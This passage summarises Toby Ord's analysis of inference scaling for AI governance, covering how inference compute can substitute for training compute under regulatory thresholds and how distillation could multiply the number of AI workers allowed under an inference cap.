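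In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Toby Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that matches one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times as much compute per task. A law that counted only training compute would miss the first model. He suggests adding a second, lower training threshold for models that developers have prepared for heavy inference, though he warns that this would blur a clear rule. Another option is to test what models can do with a large inference budget. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) instead proposes a single score, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. In Ord's example, four orders of magnitude of inference compute make up for three of training compute, so inference would get three quarters as much weight as training.

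If each task takes 100 times as much compute, the same inference cap allows a hundredth as many workers, but this effect may not last. Ord describes how developers can train a new model to reproduce the results of an older one that reasons at length, without needing the extra inference compute. DeepMind did this repeatedly with AlphaGo Zero, its program for the board game Go, until the final version played at a professional level without searching ahead. Ord is not sure the method will work as well for language models. If it does, a cap that allowed 10,000 expert workers could allow a million after a single release, long before an annual review.
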